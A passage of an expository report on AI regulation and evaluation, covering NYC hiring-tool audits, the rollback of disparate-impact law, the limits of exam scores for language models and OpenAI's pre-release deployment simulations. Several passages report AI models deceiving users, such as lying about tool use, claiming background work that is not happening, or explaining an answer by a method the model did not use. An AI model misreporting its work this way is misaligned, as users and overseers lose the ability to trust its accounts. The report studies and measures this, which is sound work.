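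At the interim stage, the regulator can instead inspect the signal and require the conservative algorithm only when the signal is unfavourable. The regulator's payoff rises to 2.75, less the inspection cost c, and the lender's profit is 3.75. The regulator can save most of that cost by inspecting only when the lending was risky and the economy is unstable. If the lender complies, that happens a quarter of the time, so the regulator's payoff is 2.75 − c/4.

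The case against judging by results alone is weaker than this comparison suggests. If a milder penalty only reduced the lender's profit to zero, the lender would choose the risky algorithm after a favourable signal and the conservative one otherwise. The regulator would get the full 2.75 without inspecting anything. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty can work here, but say it might fail if, for example, an unfavourable signal still left some chance of a stable economy. They also accept that judging by results may be enough where the training data closely resemble later conditions and the penalties are effective.

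Disparate-impact law resembles the less laborious form of inspection. If a hiring tool produces different results for different groups, the court asks whether the employer had a good reason for using it, such as evidence that it predicts job performance. This works only if someone measures the results and the employer records how it chose the tool.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required employers to measure those results since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing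 by the law firm DLA Piper. None of these duties requires a good ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply, though this would give rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the audits use historical data from the employer's own use of the tool or, in some circumstances, from other employers' use. They are therefore based on deployed behaviour, but the applicants may be another employer's, and the Epic sepsis model showed how poorly one institution's results can apply to another. The rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. If recruiters ignore the women whom a tool recommends, an audit of the tool alone will not detect this.

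For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores much of the distribution of scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviewed only those 20 would see no women.

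The audit criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) add governance and risk assessment to the disparate impact analysis that the law requires, on the grounds that mathematical measures alone do not capture the effects of bias.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of only nineteen audits published in the law's first six months. This count doesn't show what share of covered employers complied, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to disclose a decision that it doesn't. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to publish an audit.

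In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication.

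All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review could not show how many others should have published them but had not, which may be the larger failure.

The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relies mainly on complaints, and rejected candidates don't see the selection rates for men and women. The city accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another, and promised better complaint handling and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

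### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Local rules matter more now because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

The main statute for credit is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its implementing regulation, Regulation B, had referred since 1977 to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing the test, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that about 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal and most opposed it. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its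 supervision and enforcement.

The legal dispute is partly about the meaning of "on the basis of". The bureau argued that a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race does not refer to effects, and that liability for effects could push lenders into balancing their decisions by race, which may be unconstitutional. The plaintiffs challenging the rule reply that the Supreme Court read similar language as covering effects in *Griggs*, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Two of the plaintiffs are companies that help lenders detect discrimination in their credit models, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

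Under the new rule, a lender still breaks the law if it intentionally uses a neutral criterion as a proxy for race to disadvantage people. This shifts the inquiry from the lender's results to its process, which works badly for algorithms because a model can learn such a proxy from past data without anyone at the lender intending it or knowing about it. The lender's emails and design documents would then contain no evidence of intent, however much its lending differed by race.

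Despite the rule, mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states, including New Jersey, recognise such claims in their own laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects in areas such as credit cards, personal loans and car finance. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

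In employment, the disparate-impact doctrine is part of Title VII itself, so an agency cannot repeal it. But in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, decided to close nearly all complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Workers can still take such complaints to court. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Uniform Guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII where they allow liability for effects alone.

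The EEOC sent a rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its guidelines for White House review on 16 October 2026, and planned for it to take effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* expects those parts to include the guidance on identifying adverse impact, which contains the four-fifths rule. Employers may not entirely welcome the change. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that they would lose the protection that came from validating a test according to the guidelines, while remaining liable under the statute.

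The EEOC also plans to end federal requirements to report or keep much of the data used to compare groups of workers and applicants. In November 2026 it submitted a rule for review that would end the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by job category, race, ethnicity and sex, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). A separate proposal would end the duty to keep data for analysing hiring procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Rejected candidates could still sue over a hiring algorithm's results, but would find it much harder to prove a disparate impact if the employer had not kept these data.

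## Language models that pass professional exams

A language model's exam score is of little use to a law firm unless it predicts how well the model does legal work. American law may require an employer to show that a hiring test is related to the job, but a company can advertise its model's exam score without showing any such connection.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. American law graduates normally have to pass the bar exam before they can practise. Researchers linked to Stanford's centre for legal informatics and the legal technology company Casetext had run the test. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reports that the model passed the multiple-choice portion and both components of the written portion, with a combined score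 of 297 out of 400. Arizona, which sets a high pass mark, requires 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

GPT-4's score was a clear pass, but the claim that it was in the "top 10%" was doubtful. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of that figure and found that the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The researchers who tested GPT-4 had mentioned in a footnote that they used a chart from a recent sitting, and the chart that fits best comes from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On the chart for a July sitting, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

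Martínez then compared GPT-4 with people taking the exam for the first time, using official averages and assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The table gives the estimated percentiles.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

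The paper's abstract gives 48, not 45, for the whole exam in the last row. The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Much of the disagreement is about which group to compare GPT-4 with, which affects its percentile but not its answers. The essay column matters more to a law firm because essays are closer to a lawyer's work than multiple-choice questions. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems in how the researchers had graded the essays, so even the 15th percentile is uncertain.

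A model may also have been trained on the exam questions. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that OpenAI described checks for leaked test questions on ordinary benchmarks but did not mention such checks for the bar exam in its documentation. The risk may be smaller than it sounds, because the researchers used the July 2022 exam and OpenAI has said that most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

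Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and many exam questions are now too easy to tell the best models apart. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, assembled 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, including exams for law school, graduate school and the civil service. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 answered 84% correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the questions from the graduate and business school exams may be too easy because they make such low demands.

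Samples of paid work are more informative than exams. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations for tasks from their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. In the first results, published in September 2025, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its newer GPT-5.2. This is impressive, but OpenAI both built the test and sells the model. Lawyers also spend much of their day finding out what the task is, whereas the test supplied complete instructions and the necessary files for each task.

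### Why exams work for people

A bar exam covers a small part of a lawyer's job. Candidates do not have to calm a distressed client, notice that a page of a contract is missing, or remember in May what a witness said in March. Examiners can leave such things out because, in people, the skills an exam tests usually come with others that it doesn't. Almost anyone who can pass the bar exam can also do these things or will soon learn. A driving examiner likewise assumes that a candidate can recognise a cyclist.

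The bar exam is a limited measure of legal ability even for people. Martínez notes that it covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's result is even harder to interpret because the model had absorbed an enormous amount of text in training, which in effect turned a closed-book exam into an open-book one.

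Burden treats this as a matter of external validity, or whether a test still measures the same thing in a different kind of subject. A written intelligence test may be valid for people, but a dog would score zero on it despite having some intelligence. A test could instead overestimate a language model's abilities, because a model can write far better than most people and still lack abilities that good writing would imply in a person.

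Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put the argument formally. Take a concept such as the haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels every relevant text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few questions to discover it. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

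if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Any person who answers all of S correctly has therefore understood the concept. For a language model, the same inference depends on F_l, the set of interpretations that models can hold. If F_l equals F_h, the exam works for models too. If F_l contains a wrong interpretation that gives correct answers on all of S, a model can pass without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

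The condition that F_l equal F_h is stricter than an examiner needs. An exam would still be sound if models misunderstood a concept in ways no person would, provided that all those misunderstandings led to wrong answers on it. Whether they do is an empirical question.

It helps to divide stable transferable competence into four parts, because a system can have one and lack another:

- Stability under rewording: the model still succeeds when someone changes the form of a question and keeps its content.
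- Transfer: success on one task goes with success on related tasks.
- Consistency across runs: the model succeeds again when someone repeats the same task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so this can fail even when nothing has changed.
- Persistence across versions: the developer's next model can still do what the last one could.

### Two models that both score 90%

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo distinguishes task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation (Burden calls them performance-oriented and capability-oriented). Task-oriented evaluation reports how well a system did on a set of tasks. Ability-oriented evaluation estimates a system's ability from those results and from how much of that ability each task requires.

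Suppose two models take an exam with 100 questions, of which 40 are easy, 40 moderate and 20 hard. Model A answers every easy and moderate question correctly, but only half of the hard ones. Model B gets 90% right at every level because it occasionally misreads a question. Both score 90%, but how well each would do a firm's own work depends on what that work is.

| Mix of tasks (easy, moderate, hard) | Model A | Model B |
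|---|---|---|
| Exam: 40%, 40%, 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Routine work: 70%, 25%, 5% | 97.5% | 90% |
| Difficult cases: 10%, 20%, 70% | 65% | 90% |

The exam score alone predicts 90% for every mix. That is right for Model B, but for Model A it is far too low for routine work and much too high for difficult cases. The firm could have made the better prediction from the same exam by sorting the answers by difficulty, though the estimate would be rough. Ten correct answers out of 20 hard questions are compatible with a true rate from 27% to 73%, so Model A's success on difficult cases could lie between 49% and 81%.

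Real models with equal scores also differ in this way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on test images held back from the same collection as the training images, but their accuracy varied much more on deliberately pixelated images. Software that grades eye disease showed the same pattern when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because neither the training data nor the held-back test determines which of many possible solutions a model will learn.

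That result is awkward for both kinds of evaluation. An accuracy test could not distinguish the 50 copies, and neither could an account of their training, which differed only in the random numbers. An evaluator had to test the copies under the changed conditions to tell them apart.

The problem is harder for general-purpose models. The tool that flags bleeding on head scans has one task, so its evaluators know what to measure and on which patients. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that a model trained to predict missing words has no such obvious target. Evaluators therefore test broad capabilities, whose link to real tasks is "often quite tenuous".

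### Rewording

Trivial formatting changes altered the safety scores that Stanovsky and colleagues measured, and exam-style questions have a similar weakness. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which changing the order of the multiple-choice answers affected performance, which is unlikely to happen with a human candidate who knows the answer.

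*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that tested whether results survive rewording, using models that apply a company's rules and choose what to do next. With reasoning switched off, answering in a single token (a short unit of text) seemed to improve models' ability to recognise when they should call a software tool by 10.5 percentage points. When the researchers reworded the same 248 items, the advantage fell to 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 10.5. They concluded that the effect depended on the wording. The benefit of letting the model reason before it answers did replicate, at 21.8 points with an interval from 16.1 to 27.8.

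A large difference between two methods may well remain when the questions are reworded, but a difference of a few points may result from how someone happened to write them. Differences that small often decide which model comes first in a published ranking.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that pass an exam question can use the concept behind it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had each model use the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing an example under given constraints, and editing a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

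The potemkin rate is the share of these later questions that a model got wrong. Across the seven models it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples, but the researchers doubled this error rate so that 1 would equal chance, since someone guessing would classify half of the examples correctly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. It does make the results look worse, though the paper discloses it, and the 40% for producing examples is high without any doubling.

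The post's other objection, that people can also define concepts they cannot apply, is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a person who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes. For example, one model explains an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then writes lines that don't rhyme. But they did not test people on the same questions. The study therefore shows that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept, but it doesn't show how much better the same evidence would be for a person.

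The researchers simulated a harder exam that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions.

The researchers also asked each model to judge its own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in about 32% of cases, compared with fewer than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, disagreed with itself in only 2% of cases. Longer reasoning seems to have made these models more consistent but not always correct, since DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks.

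*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) offers a milder reading, in which the models have some of the capacities that make up understanding but integrate them poorly. In one of its examples, Anthropic's model Claude did a calculation and explained its answer by describing a sound method, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had used a different one. On this account, one cannot tell from a wrong answer whether the model lacks a capacity, has it but fails to use it, or uses it and then overrides the result. Under either reading, a law firm cannot assume that a model that explains a rule correctly will also apply it correctly.

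*TempoBench* (2025) found a comparable gap between following a process and explaining it. Leading models simulated the steps of a system correctly 75% to 96% of the time. When they had to identify the conditions that caused a given step, their precision (the share of the conditions they named that were correct) never exceeded 66%. Most wrong answers included too many conditions, much as a lawyer might wrongly blame an accident on every event that preceded it.

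The seven models in the Potemkin study are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of it on the leading models of 2026. A related experiment, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), tested recent models on problems about beams, turbine disks and other structures, along with near-identical versions that contained a hidden impossibility. In both planned comparisons of a newer model with an older one, the newer model rejected more of the impossible versions in all five designs. This is progress on a skill that professional work requires and exams seldom test, since exam questions nearly always have answers.

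Weaker models sometimes identified the flaw but calculated an answer anyway. One of them identified a problem in eight replies, but five of those still gave numbers for a state that could not exist, such as the remaining bending moment in a beam loaded past the point of collapse. Seven strong models solved at least 22 of the 25 items in one tier of the test, but they missed a false premise 43 times in another tier, and in 25 of those cases their replies did not examine the premise at all. An engineer who could solve the first set would rarely miss so many false premises in the second.

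### Common factors

*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues from findings like these that benchmark performance should not be used as a reliable indicator of a language model's general cognitive capabilities. That seems too strong, because a model's results on one benchmark help predict its results on others.

More than a century ago, psychologists noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they developed factor analysis to summarise such patterns. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks. They found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained most of the differences between models. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single dimension captured about 80% of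 the variation across a set of standard benchmarks. A buyer who knows that one model beats another by a wide margin on several tests can reasonably expect it to do better on another test of the same general type.

Abilities can share a common factor without depending on each other. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have both bigger feet and more schooling. Larger models trained on more data may likewise improve at law, chemistry and arithmetic together, even if nothing in the models connects the three. In that case, the correlation is useful for comparing models of different sizes, but less useful for predicting whether a particular model that passes the law questions will cope with a client.

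The pattern also has exceptions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 28 models and found settings where more capable models made worse forecasts. The effect was stronger among the 11 models run with reasoning switched on, so insufficient reasoning doesn't explain it.

### Ability scales

ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method developed by Zhou and colleagues, estimates a model's abilities without comparing it with other models. It uses 18 scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, and the ability to recognise what one doesn't know. Written rubrics describe how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to all 16,108 questions, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings agreed on by five people.

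The researchers measured a model's ability on each scale by plotting its success rate against the demand level. At each level they used only questions whose other demands were no higher, so that a reasoning question requiring obscure chemistry wouldn't lower the model's measured reasoning ability. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The evaluator predicts failure and can attribute it to the second scale, where the task demands 4 and the model has only 2.

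Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to estimate each model's chance of success from a question's demands. They tested it on 15 models. On questions drawn from the same collection, its AUROC averaged about 0.84, where random ranking would give 0.5, and its predicted success rates differed from the observed rates by about one percentage point on average. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the questions ranked them equally well, but its probabilities were less accurate. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the random forest took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

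Evidence of transfer would have to come from prediction on new tasks and new benchmarks, which is a harder test than prediction within one collection. The paper reports that the demand levels had their largest advantage over the rival methods on this harder test. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks. This figure needs checking against the paper, because the preprint reports a different measure, an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and the two may have been confused in the summary. Accuracy can also mislead when a model is strong, since anyone who predicted that o1 would succeed on every question in the collection would be right 84% of the time.

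A person who knows only what a question demands and how a language model did on other questions can predict far better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. This is the best evidence that language models have abilities in a useful sense. Looking at what questions demand also explains results that seem contradictory. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second demands more.

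The scales become unreliable at the high levels that professional work often requires. When the researchers fitted a curve to a model's results, they fixed it at zero success at level 20 and gave this artificial point half of the total weight. This assumption hardly affects the estimated ability of a weak model that already fails at level 3, but it partly determines the estimate for a strong model that still succeeds at level 5. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies similar scales to jobs and has the same shortage of hard questions. None of its questions reached level 5 on any scale, and few reached level 4. All the questions required language, but 97% required it only at levels 1 and 2, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can draft a difficult contract.

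The level numbers also need a meaning outside the collection. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) would define them by the share p of the world's population that could answer a question:

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer has level 2, and a question that one in 10,000 can answer has level 4. This scale would avoid the problem with GPT-4's percentile, which ranged from the 90th to the 45th depending on which candidates Martínez compared it with. But nobody has tested a sample of the world's population, so the researchers used a language model to adjust the success rates of the people who took the tests.

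In paid work, a model often runs as an agent, inside a scaffold of software that lets it open files, search and run programs. Its success depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a firm that changes the scaffold would have reason to test again, even if it keeps the model. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses data on 5,230 tasks attempted by 497 agents, built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. The aim is to predict how hard a task will be from its description, before any agent tries it.

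### Time horizons

The difficulty of agents' tasks can also be measured by how long the tasks take people. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, which is evidence of an ability that extends from one software task to another.

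*BRIDGE* (2026) also supports this. It estimated each task's difficulty only from which models solved it, and the estimates tracked the time people needed. The best models it covered, from 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people roughly 1.4 to 2.5 hours. Progress since then has been fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

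A success rate of 50% would get a junior lawyer dismissed, so the 80% horizon is closer to what an employer needs. METR fits a curve of this form, where t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon, and b a number that sets how steeply success declines:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × 4^(−1/b). The smaller b is, the more gradually success declines around h, and the further the 80% horizon falls below h. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimates in late 2025 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a b of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes. This last figure extends the curve further than the data justify, but it illustrates that a model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

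Despite the gap, the 80% horizon is still growing. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that it doubles about every four months. If that pace continues, models will soon reliably complete many tasks that they complete unreliably today, though there will always be longer tasks that they complete only sometimes.

How fast success declines with task length may also depend on the kind of work, so a law firm cannot assume that a horizon measured on programming tasks applies to its own work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses thousands of ratings from workers who judged models' responses to labour-market tasks. It counts a rating of 7 or more as acceptable and estimates a separate curve of success against task length for each model.

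A success rate of 80% could mean that a model always completes the same 80% of tasks, or that it has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. The first kind of model would have an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task five times in a row, while the second would have a 33% chance (0.8^5). Comparing several attempts helps only with the second kind, because the first gets the same result on a task every time.

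*τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, tested consistency by repeating simulated customer service tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on all eight attempts in fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks, far below its success rate on a single attempt. The bar exam researchers could not have seen this weakness by giving the exam once. People are inconsistent too, but few competent shop assistants would process a refund correctly one day and refuse an identical one the next.

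### New versions

People stay about as competent from one year to the next, but when a firm relies on a language model, the developer usually replaces it within a year. The replacement is better on average, but averages can hide tasks it does worse, as they hid Waymo's school bus fault.

Small tests can't reliably show whether a competence has persisted from one model to the next. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) compared three generations of OpenAI's models on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. GPT-3.5 had scored 45.1%, GPT-4 75.7% and GPT-4o 75.0%. But GPT-4o answered only 20 sample questions, 15 of them correctly, so its true rate could have been anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The result is therefore compatible with a serious decline. The engineering experiment gives better evidence, since the newer models there improved in every design.

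For models of 2024 and 2025, an exam score was decent evidence of performance on other written questions of similar difficulty, and ability scales let an evaluator predict which of those questions a model would fail. The score was much weaker evidence that the model could apply a rule it had stated. The leading models of 2026 complete far longer tasks and, at least in engineering, more often notice when a problem is impossible. They probably have more transferable competence than GPT-4 did, but the tests that could show how much more are either too easy for them or too short. No one has shown, for any generation of models, the close connection between tested and untested skills that lets a licensing board rely on a few days of exams.

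A law firm could test a model more directly with its own closed cases. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends two practices from data science that would suit such a test. The firm would choose cases that closed after the model's training data ended, so that the model cannot have memorised the outcome. It would also set aside whole groups of cases, such as everything from one area of law, to see whether a method that worked elsewhere still works there. In addition, the firm could run each case several times, repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model, and have two lawyers write the instructions independently to check whether rewording affects the results. Together, these steps would test all the parts of competence that a single exam score leaves open.

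## OpenAI's forecasts of behaviour in production

Before OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT model, it predicts how the model will behave by testing it on conversations that people had with the previous one. The new model writes the next reply in each conversation, and OpenAI counts the bad replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, calls this deployment simulation. A law firm that tests a model on its closed cases uses the same approach on a far smaller scale.

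The method forecasts prevalence, the share of conversations or tasks in which a given misbehaviour occurs. It relies on production traffic, which is what real users send to a released system. Most tests before release use prompts that people wrote or chose because models tend to fail on them. These prompts can show how badly a model behaves under pressure, but a model that fails on 10% of them might fail one real user in a thousand or one in a million.

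### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI plans to replace model Y with model X. The simulation has five steps.

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and removes Y's reply and everything after it.
2. X writes the next reply, in software that imitates the live product as closely as possible.
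3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another language model grades each reply against a fixed description of every listed misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After X's release, OpenAI grades X's real conversations in the same way and compares the two rates.

Like the hospital that took a random sample of head scans, OpenAI doesn't have to know what types of case there are, because the old conversations already contain the mix. It looks for failures in the new model's replies. The forecast uses no information about how OpenAI trained the new model.

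The simulation stops after one reply, so it misses any effects of users responding differently to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

OpenAI studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and an automatic filter removed identifying information. The sample left out ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, requests from software that connects directly to OpenAI's models, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The rates therefore describe ordinary chat and may not hold for, say, a law firm that uploads contracts through an enterprise account.

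The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful replies, such as harassment or encouragement of a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern deception, such as telling the user that work is continuing in the background when it isn't.

Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes in both. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, an otherwise accurate forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true figure, so the forecast will look accurate.

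### Forecasts of direction

For nine of the categories, OpenAI also reports how each new model does on an older test, made up of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Three changes of model across these nine categories give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the older test did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of the changes that large.

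Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an extremist reply to any of those prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the hard prompts seven. That makes the simulation's lead much smaller, although a test on which every model scores zero has a serious defect.

Before a release, a developer can see which rates the simulation forecasts will change by a factor of at least 1.5, but not which ones actually will, so it cannot count on the 92%. Going by the paper's rounded figures, the simulation forecast a change that large in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those. One of the two errors was large. The simulation forecast that the rate of help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half with GPT-5.2, but it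 rose by about a quarter.

### The same rate as the last model

OpenAI's forecasts of the rates look accurate on two measures. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

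But some of these misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the result. A naive forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 in every category has a correlation of about 0.87 and a median error of a factor of about 1.5, calculated from the published rates. The simulation's forecast for the same release has a correlation of 0.88 and a median error of a factor of 1.5.

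Williams and colleagues had predicted, before they saw the results, that the simulation would beat this naive forecast. They scored both by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. If a misbehaviour occurs K times in N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

For rare events, the simulation's score minus the naive forecast's score is close to:

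d = θ ln(b/p) + p − b

Here θ is the new model's real rate, K/N, and b is the old model's rate. A positive d counts against the simulation. The table shows six of the 20 categories, and all figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
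| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
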